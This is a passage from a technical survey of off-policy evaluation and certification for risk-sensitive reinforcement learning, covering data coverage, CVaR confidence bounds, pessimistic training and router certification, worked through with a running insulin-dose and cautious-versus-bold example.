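Jiang and Xie also describe looser measures of coverage that use the structure of the model. If the values are linear in a few features of the state and action, the data need only cover the relevant directions in feature space, even if C_π is infinite. Records of insulin doses of 2 and 6 units could then cover a dose of 4. But this relies on an assumption about how patients respond between the recorded doses. An evaluator of the tail is looking for sudden drops in returns, and a drop at 4 units would violate that assumption.

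### Covering one policy or all policies

Some theorems require all-policy coverage, meaning that C_π stays below a fixed limit for every policy under consideration. Sometimes no dataset can meet this requirement. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which each path is a separate policy. With two actions and ten decisions there are 1,024 paths, so however the data are spread, some policy has a coefficient of at least 1,024. Chen and colleagues note that coverage of every state and action is often unrealistic because the learner cannot control how past data were collected.

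An evaluator with a fixed target policy needs the data to cover only that policy, so the relevant single-policy concentrability coefficient is the one for the target. Papers on learning usually define this coefficient for the optimal policy, because the goal in learning is to find a policy almost as good. A low value for the optimal policy doesn't mean that the log covers the policy the developers trained.

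The ratio of the two policies' action probabilities is known if the log includes the explorer's probabilities, but the ratio of their state visits is hard to calculate because it depends on the environment's transitions. An evaluator can estimate this second ratio for states in the log. The calculation leaves out any state the explorer never recorded, even though that state's ratio may be the largest.

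### What risk-sensitive objectives require

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study how much recorded data an algorithm needs to learn a good policy for a broad class of risk measures. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

$$\max_b \{\, b + E[u(G-b)] \,\}$$

where u is a utility function that never falls as returns rise and never gets steeper. With u(x) equal to x/α for negative x and 0 otherwise, this is the CVaR formula.

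Let an episode have H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let the environment have S states. For static CVaR, Wang and colleagues prove that with K recorded episodes the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$\frac{H^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{C^* S}{K}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a small rounding term. C* is the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy, taken at the step where it is largest. To keep the bound the same, an evaluator who moves from the worst 5% to the worst 1% needs 25 times as many episodes.

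C* involves only the original states and actions, which is encouraging for long episodes. The algorithm also tracks the return so far, using a budget that shrinks as rewards arrive, but the budget follows a known rule, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn it from data. If the explorer had to cover every combination of state and budget, the coefficient in the ten-decision example would be 5.8 million again, because the explorer almost never reaches the last decision having collected nine rewards of 1. The main theorem assumes that each state and action gives a fixed reward, and an appendix extends the result to random rewards.

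The factor of 1/α² probably overstates how many episodes are needed to evaluate a fixed policy. In a one-decision problem, no weight exceeds C_π, and returns below the α-quantile occur with probability at most α. By the variance formula for CVaR, the variance per episode is then at most $C_\pi D^2/\alpha$, where D is the range of returns, so the number of episodes needed grows only as 1/α. Wang and colleagues' algorithm sets its safety margins from the range of possible values instead of their variance, and Chen and colleagues describe guarantees based on such margins as generally suboptimal.

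Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any algorithm, but for CVaR its risk-dependent factor is zero whenever α is below 1 − 1/(2H), where H is the number of steps. With ten steps, the bound is therefore uninformative for every α below 0.95.

Other risk measures can require much more data. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, study the entropic risk measure, $-\frac{1}{\theta}\log E[e^{-\theta G}]$, applied again at every step. A larger positive θ means more aversion to risk. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with θ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, their lower bound is about six times as high at θ = 0.5 as for the mean return, and 220 times as high at θ = 1.

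The exponential comes from how this measure weights outcomes. With returns between 0 and 10 and θ = 1, the lowest return gets about 22,000 times the weight of the highest. CVaR at α = 0.05 multiplies an outcome's weight by at most 20.

Bahrami and colleagues' upper bound also requires the optimal policy to reach every state with positive probability, and the bound grows as the probability of reaching the least-visited state falls. Earlier work on this objective required data that covered arbitrary policies under altered transitions. The alterations are relevant because a nested risk measure behaves like an average in an environment where bad transitions are more likely, so a state that the target policy almost never visits can still matter a great deal.

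### When the ratio has no upper limit

A finite concentrability coefficient is often too much to ask when there are infinitely many states. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, replace it with a limit on how often the ratio is large. If ω(s) is the target's long-run share of visits to state s divided by the explorer's, their condition is

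$$P_\beta\big(\omega(S) \ge x\big) \le c\,x^{-k}$$

for some constant c and some k above 1. This is the same kind of tail index that an evaluator can use to check weights.

They give the example of a queue that grows longer under the target than under the explorer. Suppose the queue has at least s people with probability 0.5ˢ under the explorer and 0.6ˢ under the target. Each additional person multiplies the ratio of the target's probability to the explorer's by 1.2, so the ratio has no upper limit, but very long queues are so rare under the explorer that k is about 3.8. If the target's probability is 0.8ˢ instead, k falls to about 1.5.

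When k is above 2, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of recorded steps. When k is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly. Mehrabi and Wager show that no method can improve on that slower rate across the class of problems they consider.

The estimator is doubly robust and caps the ratio of state visits. In states where the ratio exceeds the cap, the recorded data correct the model less than they should, so the estimate depends more on the model. This is a better compromise than capping a purely weighted estimate, but it works only if the model is accurate in those states.

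In the one-decision example with action weights capped at 2, the expected estimate of the failure probability is still 0.00975 when an accurate model is added. If the model instead treats the cautious action as perfectly safe, the expected estimate is 0.007, the same as capping gives without a model.

Mehrabi and Wager prove their results for mean rewards, not for CVaR. They still require a limit on the ratio of action probabilities, so their condition helps with rarely visited states but not with actions missing from the data.

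### Bounds when the environment may change

Even a log that covers the target policy well contains data only from the environment in which the explorer ran. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) calculates the worst mean return that the target could have if every transition probability may rise or fall by up to a factor of Λ. The evaluator chooses Λ. Setting Λ = 1 gives ordinary off-policy evaluation, and as Λ grows the result approaches the worst possible outcome.

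At each step, the worst case has a simple form. If V is the value of the next state, its lowest possible average is

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}E[V] + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\Big)\text{CVaR}_{1/(\Lambda+1)}(V)$$

With Λ = 2, the cautious action has a mean return of 0.945 and a CVaR of 0.835 at level 1/3. The formula gives 0.89, which would be its mean return if the failure rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%.

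Bennett and colleagues call their bounds sharp because no tighter ones are possible from the same information. The bounds can allow for hidden influences, such as a warning light missing from the log. Their estimator can remain valid when parts of it are wrong, but the bounds are then wider than necessary. The problem isn't easy even with the target policy's own records, because the worst-case environment may send the policy to states it rarely visits in the recorded environment.

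These bounds are for the mean return, but CVaR is easy to calculate by hand in the one-decision example. If every failure rate doubles, the target's CVaR falls from −1.145 to −3.29. If the rates rise by a factor of slightly more than five, the worst 5% of episodes are all failures and the CVaR is −10. A change in the environment that has a modest effect on the mean can therefore greatly reduce the CVaR.

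A larger Λ doesn't protect against failures missing from the log, because multiplying an estimated probability of zero by any finite factor leaves it at zero. If the target policy always takes the cautious action and the log contains no failures of that action, the estimated CVaR is 1 at every finite Λ, although the true value is −0.1.

### Extrapolating beyond the log

To get a bound between "nothing bad happens" and "the worst happens every time", an evaluator has to make an assumption about what the log doesn't contain. One such assumption is that similar actions have similar risks. In the example with a third action, suppose that action resembles the cautious one closely enough for engineers to justify a 2% limit on its failure rate. The lower bound on the target's CVaR then rises from −3.33 to −1.18. The engineers can't test this limit against the log, because the explorer never took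 the action, so they need evidence from somewhere else.

The evaluator can also assume that the tail has a regular shape, as Kuang and colleagues' quantile method does. Extreme-value methods go further by fitting a curve, commonly a generalised Pareto distribution, to outcomes beyond a moderately bad threshold and extending it to outcomes nobody has seen. With an explorer's data, the evaluator would have to fit the curve to weighted records, and a few records with large weights could determine its shape.

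Extrapolating this way assumes, much as Deo and Murthy's samplers do, that the worst outcomes arise in roughly the same way as moderately bad ones. The running example has no moderately bad outcomes to learn from. A diabetes log might be more informative, because many mild episodes of low blood glucose could indicate how often severe ones will occur, though not how often the insulin pump will break.

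## Confidence bounds and the decision to certify

Before developers deploy the target, they need a lower limit that its true CVaR is unlikely to fall below, so they can compare it with the lowest CVaR they will accept. Suppose that, in the one-decision example, they require a CVaR of at least −2.3 at α = 0.05. The target's true CVaR is −1.145, so it meets this requirement, but the evaluator doesn't know that and has only the explorer's 1,000 records.

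### From a confidence band to a limit on CVaR

A confidence band is a pair of curves that enclose the whole true CDF, F, with probability at least 1 − δ. Chandak and colleagues build one from confidence intervals at a few chosen returns, called key points. At a key point κ, the weighted indicator w · 1{G ≤ κ} has mean F(κ), so any valid confidence interval for the mean of a bounded variable gives an interval for F(κ). Because a CDF never falls as the return rises, an upper limit at κ also holds at every lower return, and a lower limit at κ holds at every higher one. If the error probabilities of the intervals add up to at most δ, the band encloses all of F with probability at least 1 − δ.

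The usual confidence band for unweighted samples doesn't apply directly to weighted records, because it relies on each record raising the estimated CDF by 1/n. Weighted records raise it by unequal amounts that may not add up to 1.

The lower limit on CVaR is the CVaR of the worst CDF inside the band. This is the band's upper edge, which puts as much probability on low returns as the band allows. In the example, let U be the upper limit on the failure probability. The worst CDF puts probability U on −10 and fills the rest of the worst 5% with returns of 1, so for U below 0.05

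$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05} \ge \frac{-10\,U + (0.05 - U)}{0.05} = 1 - 220\,U$$

If U is 0.05 or more, the limit is −10, a bound the evaluator already knew before seeing any data. A CVaR of at least −2.3 requires U to be at most 0.015.

This calculation needs a key point just below 1. With key points only at −10 and 2, the band would allow nearly all the remaining probability to lie just above −10, and the limit would stay at about −10 however many records the evaluator had. Extra key points prevent this, but each one uses up part of δ. Chandak and colleagues use cross-validation to choose where to place the key points.

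They also offer bootstrap limits, computed by resampling the log many times and recalculating the CVaR each time. These limits are often much tighter but have no guarantee, and they are badly wrong when the log is missing a failure that can happen. If none of the explorer's cautious actions failed, no resampled log contains a cautious failure either, and the bootstrap would put the lower limit at about −0.3.

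### The price of a uniform bound

Huang and colleagues bound the error of the whole CDF with a single number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clipped estimate differs from the true CDF at every return by at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4\,w_{\max}\ln(4/\delta)}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,w_2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight and $w_2$ the average squared weight under the explorer. Multiplying ε by D/α, where D is the range of returns, gives a limit on the error in CVaR.

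In the example, $w_{\max}$ is 4.75, $w_2$ is 4.52 and D/α is 240. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records, ε is 0.48, so the error in CVaR could be as large as 115. The returns span only 12, so this bound is vacuous. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 9.2 million records. Applying the band directly avoids the factor D/α but still takes about 100,000 records to give any limit above −10.

The bound for the doubly robust estimator is even looser. For the same 1,000 records, it allows an error of 3.7 in a CDF, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The bound doesn't shrink when the model is accurate, and Huang and colleagues leave finding one that does as an open problem.

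The uniform bound requires many episodes because ε has to cover the CDF at high returns as well as low ones. The variance per episode is about 3.5 at the top of the CDF and 0.0228 at −10. CVaR at a small α depends only on the lowest returns, so the decision to certify doesn't require accuracy at high returns.

### Limits fitted to the tail

An evaluator can instead bound the failure probability alone, using its own much smaller variance. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, do this with an empirical-Bernstein bound, which replaces the unknown variance with the one observed in the log. For a single threshold, the upper limit is

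$$U = \hat F + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ell}{n}} + \frac{7W\ell}{3(n-1)}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

Here F̂ is the estimated failure probability, σ̂² is the sample variance of the weighted failure indicators, W is an upper limit on the weights, and K is the number of candidate policies. With K = 1 and the expected 1,000 records, U is 0.00975 + 0.0130 + 0.0409 = 0.064, which is still above 0.05, so the limit on CVaR remains −10. Most of the gap between U and F̂ comes from the last term, which allows for a few large weights missing from the log by chance. This term shrinks as 1/n, so the bound improves quickly with more data.

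When there are only two actions and nothing else affects the risk, the evaluator can get a tighter bound by counting failures for each action. The explorer's log contains one failure in 200 cautious actions and 80 in 800 bold ones. Exact binomial limits, each with a 2.5% chance of error, put the failure rate at no more than 2.75% for cautious actions and 12.3% for bold ones. Weighting these limits by the target's action probabilities gives U = 0.032.

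| Method | Upper limit on failure probability, 1,000 records | Lower limit on CVaR | Records for a limit within 1 of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound | 0.49 | −10 | 9.2 million |
| Empirical Bernstein at one threshold | 0.064 | −10 | 23,000 |
| Separate binomial limits for each action | 0.032 | −6.1 | 9,000 |

For comparison, 1,000 episodes of the target itself, with ten failures, would give a lower limit of about −2.7.

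The factor 1/α isn't inevitable either. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate a result that Brown published in 2007 for samples from the policy under evaluation. Converted from costs to returns, it puts the chance that the true CVaR lies below the estimate by more than

$$D\,\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}$$

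at no more than δ. Errors in the other direction, where the target looks worse than it is, have a bound with the full 1/α. The dangerous error is therefore the one with the milder dependence on α. For an error of 1 in the example, the formula asks for 59,000 episodes at α = 0.05 and 295,000 at α = 0.01, a fivefold increase where a factor of 1/α would mean 25-fold. The result assumes a continuous distribution of returns, which the evaluator can arrange by adding a tiny random amount to each return.

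Later bounds by Thomas and Learned-Miller, restated by Pariente and Indelman, do not need this assumption and are tighter. The lower bound is computed by moving a small probability mass, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, from the best recorded returns to the lowest possible return and then taking the CVaR. It requires knowing the lowest possible return but not the highest.

### When the log contains no failures

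An estimated failure rate of zero has a standard error of zero, but it still has a useful upper limit. If an action fails with probability p, the chance that m independent attempts all succeed is $(1-p)^m$. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

After 200 cautious actions without a failure, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%, three times the true rate of 0.5%. The explorer's choices determine the number of attempts but carry no information about the failure rate, so the evaluator can treat that number as fixed. An action the explorer never tried has a limit of 100%.

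When a 1,000-episode log contains no cautious failures, we can combine the zero-failure limit with a limit for the bold action, each at 2.5% error. This gives a failure probability of at most 0.0235 and a CVaR of at least −4.2. The CVaR bound allows for the true value, which the estimate of −0.1 and its small standard error would rule out.

The limit applies only if the attempts are made under similar conditions. If all 200 cautious actions took place in good weather, they provide little evidence about how cautious actions would turn out in a storm.

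### What a log has to keep

*Coverage Cliffs* asks how many records an operator needs to certify a policy and what happens when the log has discarded some of its detail. The operator chooses among K candidate policies, for example rules that decide which language model answers each request, and wants evidence that at least a share p of requests will cost no more than a fixed budget. Bourigault and Bourigault state their results for losses. In terms of returns, going over budget means returning less than some floor c, and the requirement is

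$$P_\pi(G < c) \le u, \qquad u = 1 - p$$

In the running example, c is 1 and u is 0.015.

With a full log, the number of records grows in proportion to

$$\frac{W\,u\,\log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

- W is the largest weight, 4.75 in the example.
- u is the failure probability that the operator allows.
- K is the number of candidates.
- δ is the allowed chance of certifying an unsafe policy.
- γ is the safety margin, which is u minus the safe policy's true failure probability. Here it is 0.015 − 0.00975 = 0.00525.

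For one candidate and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 7,700 records, which each method multiplies by its own constant. In simulations with very uneven logging, the empirical-Bernstein bound needed about five times that number to certify the safe candidate 90% of the time, and exact binomial limits needed about twice that number. Because the margin is squared, a policy that only just meets the requirement is hard to certify. If the target's true failure probability were 0.0125, the formula would give more than four times as many records.

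Bourigault and Bourigault construct a family of problems in which no method can improve on this scale by more than a constant factor. In these problems, each candidate always takes its own action, the explorer takes each of those actions with probability 1/W, and at most one candidate is safe. They also prove a similar result for candidates that share actions, when the candidates' risks don't overlap too much.

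The cost is much higher if the log keeps only weighted in-budget indicators, w · 1{G ≥ c}. The required number of records then grows in proportion to

$$\frac{W\,p\,\log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

This is p/u times as large, or 99 times at p = 0.99 and about 66 times in the running example. When the margin is a fixed fraction of u, cutting the failure allowance from 5% to 1% requires about five times as many records with a full log and about 25 times as many with the indicators alone.

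The indicators don't record which action failed. Suppose the explorer chooses between two actions with equal probability. A success records which action it followed, but a failure records a zero for both. One log might contain one success and two failures for action A, and one success for action B. Another might contain one success for A, and one success and two failures for B. Both logs can reduce to the same sequence of indicators, although A looks riskier in the first log and B in the second. Without knowing which action failed, the evaluator has to identify the safer one from a slight difference in their counts among thousands of successes.

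The paper's warning about CDF indicators applies to counting successes, because the CDF of losses counts acceptable outcomes. The running example uses returns, whose CDF counts bad outcomes. Its estimate F̂(t) therefore adds up the weights of the failures, using the sparse indicator, which is the useful one.

Adding two totals per candidate, the sum of all the weights and the sum of their squares, repairs a reduced log that also stores the same two sums for the in-budget records. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 4,515.625. The in-budget records account for 990.25 and 4,492.75 of these. Subtracting leaves 9.75 and 22.875 for the failures, which are enough for the empirical-Bernstein bound to give U = 0.064 again. The same type of bound applied to the in-budget records alone gives 0.21.

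### Tests on language-model routers

Simulations with two equally logged actions agreed with the theory. At p = 0.99, an exact test that used only in-budget indicators needed about 421,000 records to select and certify the safe action 90% of the time, while one that also used how often the explorer took each action needed about 6,800. The penalty disappeared when the log came from the single policy under evaluation.

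For a more realistic test, Bourigault and Bourigault used RouterBench, which records the quality and dollar cost of five language models on 36,481 prompts. The test had 32 candidate routers, a limit on the share of requests over budget, and logs in which each model was equally likely to answer. At p = 0.95, the empirical-Bernstein bound needed about 1,900 records for a 90% chance of certifying a router when it used failures, and 26,700 when it used in-budget records. With 3,640 records, the failure-based bound certified a router in every trial, and the deployed routers had an average quality of 0.607. With the in-budget bound, the operator almost always had to use the cheap default model, whose quality was 0.305.

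The gap was smaller when the logged choices were closer to those of the certified routers. It disappeared for a method that used in-budget outcomes and the weights of all records, so the gap comes from discarding information, not from CDF-based methods in general. The trials resampled a fixed pool of stored outcomes, and the paper doesn't establish how often real systems discard the necessary totals.

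A second study used 98,000 answers to mathematics problems from seven model configurations, with a limit on the number of generated tokens. For one certified router, the upper bound on the share of requests exceeding this limit was 9.7%, below the 10% allowed. On 2,000 new problems, 5.1% of its answers exceeded the limit.

Logging by the variance-minimising rule, with action probabilities proportional to π(a)√p(a), also reduced the amount of logged data required. For routers with a narrow safety margin on RouterBench, it cut this amount by a factor of 2.3 to 6.0 compared with mostly running the router under test, at least with the strongest certificate. In the mathematics study, the factor was only 1.1 to 1.3.

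All these results are for single decisions. In the ten-decision example, the largest weight is 5.8 million, so the formula gives a record count more than a million times larger for the same u and γ. Certifying long episodes from whole-episode weights is therefore infeasible unless the explorer stays very close to the target.

### A limit on frequency doesn't limit severity

The requirement in *Coverage Cliffs* limits a quantile, so it doesn't restrict how far below c a return can fall. If every failure in the running example returned −1,000 instead of −10, the target would still fail in just under 1% of episodes and satisfy the quantile limit, but its CVaR would be −194.

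A quantile certificate leads to a CVaR limit only if the evaluator knows the lowest possible return, $x_{\min}$. When u is below α,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \ge \frac{u\,x_{\min} + (\alpha-u)\,c}{\alpha}$$

With $x_{\min}$ = −10, this gives the required −2.3. With $x_{\min}$ = −1,000, the same certificate only guarantees −299.

A CVaR certificate limits the frequency and severity of bad returns together. If the highest return is 2 and CVaR is at least −2.3, a return of −1,000 can't happen more than about once in 4,700 episodes. But a certificate built this way depends on the assumed lowest return, so evaluators should report that assumption with the result.

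### Choosing among policies on the same data

The limits for a single policy assume that the evaluator chose it before looking at the log. But developers often compare several policies and want to certify the one that looks best. Choosing this way favours policies whose failures happen not to appear in the log, as with the five candidates that each relied on a different cautious action.

The standard correction divides the allowed error probability, δ, by the number of candidates, K. If each of the K limits has at most a δ/K chance of being wrong, the chance that any is wrong is at most δ, so the evaluator can pick whichever candidate looks best. This division is the source of the log(K/δ) term, and because of the logarithm, the limits loosen fairly slowly as K grows. After 200 attempts without a failure, the upper limit on an action's failure rate is 1.5% for one candidate, 2.3% for five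 and 3.7% for 100.

Leaving out the correction can invalidate the certificate. Bourigault and Bourigault tested this on RouterBench with routers whose failure rates were all slightly too high. Without the correction, a procedure with a nominal error rate of 5% certified an unsafe router in 26% of trials with 32 candidates, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. The corrected procedures did so in at most 0.8% of trials.

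The evaluator could instead use half the log to choose a policy and the other half to judge it. This leaves 100 attempts per action, and the zero-failure limit becomes 3.0%. Correcting for K candidates on the whole log gives a lower limit whenever K is below 20. In the simulations, splitting took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many records as one full-log method. On RouterBench it took 6.6 to 11 times as many, partly because the router chosen using the first half was often just inside the budget.

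Training a target policy on the explorer's data is also a form of selection. The correction requires a list of candidates fixed independently of the episodes used to evaluate them, and a policy trained on those same episodes doesn't meet that requirement. Setting K = 1 because training produced only one policy would therefore be a mistake. Developers who train the target on the explorer's data should set aside some episodes for certification from the start. Choosing a threshold or type of bound after seeing which one succeeds requires the same care.

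Researchers can also measure how risky an estimator's selections are. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider developers who use an estimator to shortlist k policies and then try them all in practice. Their SharpeRatio@k is

$$\frac{\text{best true value among the } k \text{ policies} - \text{explorer's value}}{\text{standard deviation of the } k \text{ true values}}$$

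Two estimators can have the same mean squared error, rank correlation with the true values, and success at finding the best policy, but make different mistakes. In one example, the first estimator underrates some good policies, while the second overrates some bad ones, which would then be tested. SharpeRatio@k gives the second estimator a lower score. In 70 trials across seven simulated control tasks, SharpeRatio@k and the usual regret measure agreed on the best estimator only eight times.

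The ratio requires the policies' true values, so it can benchmark estimators but can't certify a particular policy. It also uses mean returns, so a shortlist of the target and the explorer from the running example would look almost free of risk. Their means differ by only 0.11, although their CVaRs are −1.145 and −10. The standard deviation penalizes unusually high values as much as unusually low ones. If the explorer's value is 5, a shortlist with values 9 and 10 scores 10, whereas one with values 9 and 20 scores 2.7.

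### What an inconclusive verdict means

The procedure certifies a policy if the lower limit on its CVaR meets the requirement. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", which means that the data haven't established that the policy meets the requirement. To conclude that the policy is unsafe, the evaluator needs an upper limit on CVaR that lies below the requirement. The upper limit comes from the lower edge of the confidence band.

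The explorer's 1,000 records contain 81 failures, enough to put its failure rate above 6% with 95% confidence. Its CVaR is therefore −10, so the records show that the explorer is unsafe by the developers' standard. The best lower limit on the target's CVaR from the same records is −6.1, which falls short of the required −2.3 even though the target's true CVaR meets it.

The log could not realistically have certified the target, because even if none of the 200 cautious actions had failed, the binomial limits would have given a lower bound of only −4.2 on CVaR. Evaluators can calculate this bound before looking at the outcomes by assuming that the target's usual actions never failed. If the bound falls short of the requirement, a decision not to certify reflects only the size and coverage of the log. In this example, certification would take about 380 cautious actions without a failure, or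 a much longer log with a few failures.

After an inconclusive verdict, the evaluator can check whether the original records or the two weight totals would support a tighter bound, or collect more data, preferably including some of the target's own episodes. But repeating a fixed-size test after every new batch until it succeeds gives an unsafe policy many chances to pass. Betting methods avoid this problem. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each record that the failure probability is below u, multiplying the stake by 1 + λw(u − Z), where Z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a small bet size chosen before seeing that record. If the policy is unsafe, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An evaluator who fixes the betting strategy at the start can therefore check the stake after every record.

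The error rate δ limits how often an unsafe policy is certified, but a large share of certified policies can still be unsafe if most submitted policies are unsafe. Suppose developers submit 100 policies, each with its own log, and only ten are safe. A procedure that certifies half of the safe policies would pass five of them, and with δ = 0.05 it could also pass four or five of the 90 unsafe ones. Nearly half of the certified policies could then be unsafe, even though the error rate stayed within δ.

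## When pessimism about the unknown meets bold data

Developers who have only the explorer's log often train the target policy to be pessimistic, so that it avoids actions whose results the log leaves uncertain. This training justifies less scrutiny of the policy when the familiar actions are the safe ones. But a risk-seeking explorer tries bold actions far more often than cautious ones, so the familiar actions in its log are the dangerous ones.

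### How pessimistic training works

One approach subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated value and maximises the result. The penalty shrinks as relevant data accumulate. If the penalty is large enough to cover the estimation error, the result is a lower confidence bound on the true value. In longer episodes, some algorithms subtract a penalty from the reward at every step, while others learn a value function that is deliberately low.

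The other approach keeps the policy close to the explorer's behaviour. Training can penalize the policy for departing from the recorded actions, or allow only small changes to actions that a model of the explorer would produce.

*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) explains why training from a log needs this kind of restraint. An algorithm that learns values by working backwards has to estimate the value of the target policy's next action even when the log contains nothing like it. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads to the earlier states that lead to that action, and the policy learns to seek the action out.

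Staying close to the data also makes a policy easier to evaluate. In the ten-decision example, a policy that takes the cautious action 40% of the time has an average squared weight of 9.3, compared with 3.5 million for the target policy. By the usual effective sample size formula, 1,000 of the explorer's episodes would be as informative as about 107 of that policy's own.

But that policy fails in 6.2% of its decisions, so its CVaR is −10 even in the one-decision example. A policy must take the cautious action at least 89.5% of the time to reach the required CVaR of −2.3, and the explorer takes it only 20% of the time. Training that keeps the policy close to this explorer makes evaluation easier by ruling out the policies that would meet the requirement.

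### When the unfamiliar action is the cautious one

The penalty approach can fail in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple lower bound on a mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than

$$\bar G - D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return in m attempts and D is the range of possible returns. The range is 11 for the cautious action and 12 for the bold one. With the expected 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the bound is about −0.01 for the cautious action, which has 200 attempts, and 0.28 for the bold action, which has 800. A pessimistic rule therefore picks the bold action, although its true mean is 0.8 and the cautious action's is 0.945.

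If the explorer kept the same proportions, the rule would need about 8,900 records to select the cautious action. If the explorer instead tried each action 500 times, the rule would correctly select the cautious action from 1,000 records, because the bounds would be 0.34 for that action and 0.14 for the bold one.

The type of bound matters as well.

| Lower bound on the mean return | Cautious action | Bold action |
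|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Exact binomial | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Hoeffding's bound uses only the range and the number of attempts. The empirical-Bernstein bound also accounts for the much lower variance of the cautious action's returns, which produces a near tie. Exact binomial limits favour the cautious action, but they require knowing that each action has only two possible returns. The conflict therefore depends on how crude the penalty is. A penalty on the distance from recorded actions is especially crude because it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

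Research on exploratory data had already raised doubts about such penalties. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected data in simulated control tasks with a random policy and eight exploration methods that received no task reward. They then added the rewards and trained policies on the data. TD3, a standard algorithm with no protection against unfamiliar actions, usually beat three algorithms designed to stay near the data or to value unfamiliar actions pessimistically. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data reduce the need to extrapolate and make it easier to combine parts of different episodes.

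More exploration wasn't always better. In a robot-arm task, random data gave better results than data from any of the exploration methods, which had pushed the arm into low-reward positions outside its workspace. Each trained policy's score was its mean return over ten new episodes. A policy that fails on average once in 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of showing no failure in ten, so the study can't show whether unprotected training is safe in the tail.

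Later work continued to use pessimism. Sobol Mark and colleagues used it the following year to train a policy on an optimistic explorer's data, and recent risk-averse methods still keep the policy somewhat close to the logged data.

### Bounding CVaR instead of the mean

A developer who cares about the worst episodes can apply the penalty to CVaR. In the example, the exact binomial limit on the cautious action's failure rate is 2.35%, so a policy that always takes this action has a CVaR of at least −4.2 at α = 0.05. The bold action failed in 10% of attempts, so its estimated CVaR is −10, the lowest possible value, and the rule now picks the cautious action.

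This works because the bold action's danger is obvious from the log. Suppose instead that the cautious action never fails and the bold one fails in 0.5% of attempts. The true CVaR is then 1 for always taking the cautious action and 0.8 for always taking the bold one. If the log contains no failures in 200 cautious attempts and four in 800 bold ones, the lower bounds are −2.3 for the cautious action and −0.7 for the bold one. The rule picks the bold action again, because the two actions differ less in risk than in uncertainty.

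Using CVaR doesn't remove the need for a penalty either. CVaR is the lowest mean you can get by multiplying outcome probabilities by factors of up to 1/α while keeping their sum at 1. Armengol Urpí and colleagues therefore describe risk-averse training as a form of pessimism about the mean. But this reweighting can't add failures that are missing from the log.

Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, combine a penalty with a general class of risk measures. Their method covers problems with one decision per episode and requires the explorer's action probabilities. For each candidate policy, it estimates the CDF by reweighting the records and calculates the risk measure ρ from that estimate. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of

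$$\hat\rho_\pi - L\,R(\pi)$$

Here R(π) is a confidence limit on the largest error in the estimated CDF, and L is the most the risk measure can change per unit of that error. For CVaR, L is D/α, or 240 in the example. The paper's appendix defines CVaR as the average of the best outcomes, so maximising it would produce a risk-seeking policy. The lower-tail version, which averages the worst outcomes, has the same L.

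#### Contexts without overlap

In some contexts, a candidate policy may choose an action that the explorer never takes there. The method counts those contexts as worst cases by setting their contribution to the CDF to 1 at every return. It also adds their share of the records to R(π). An earlier pessimistic method for mean rewards gave an infinite penalty to every policy with such a gap, so it couldn't rank those policies. Wan and colleagues' method can still compare policies when none of them has full overlap.

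For CVaR, the deduction is larger than necessary. If 1% of contexts have no overlap, counting them as −10 instead of 1 lowers the estimated CVaR by up to 2.2. The addition to R(π) then lowers it by another 2.4. Since the estimate already assumes the worst outcome in those contexts, a valid lower limit doesn't need the second deduction.

A doubly robust version uses a model's predictions in contexts without overlap. Its R(π) includes the model's true error there, which nobody can calculate from the log, so a developer would have to replace it with a worst-case value, such as the share of contexts without overlap.

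#### What the guarantee requires

If the confidence limits hold for all candidates at once, the chosen policy's true value is at least its lower bound. The method chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, so this bound is at least as high as that of the best policy, π*. The lower bound for π* is at most 2L·R(π*) below its true value. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at most 2L·R(π*) below that of π*, however badly the explorer covered the other candidates.

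This is useful when the explorer often acts as the best policy would. But a risk-seeking explorer's data provides little coverage of the best policy for CVaR. Suppose the one-decision example has two candidate policies, always cautious and always bold. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the formula for plain weighting gives an R(π) of 2.37 for the cautious policy and 1.10 for the bold one.

| Candidate | Estimated CVaR | Penalty | Score |
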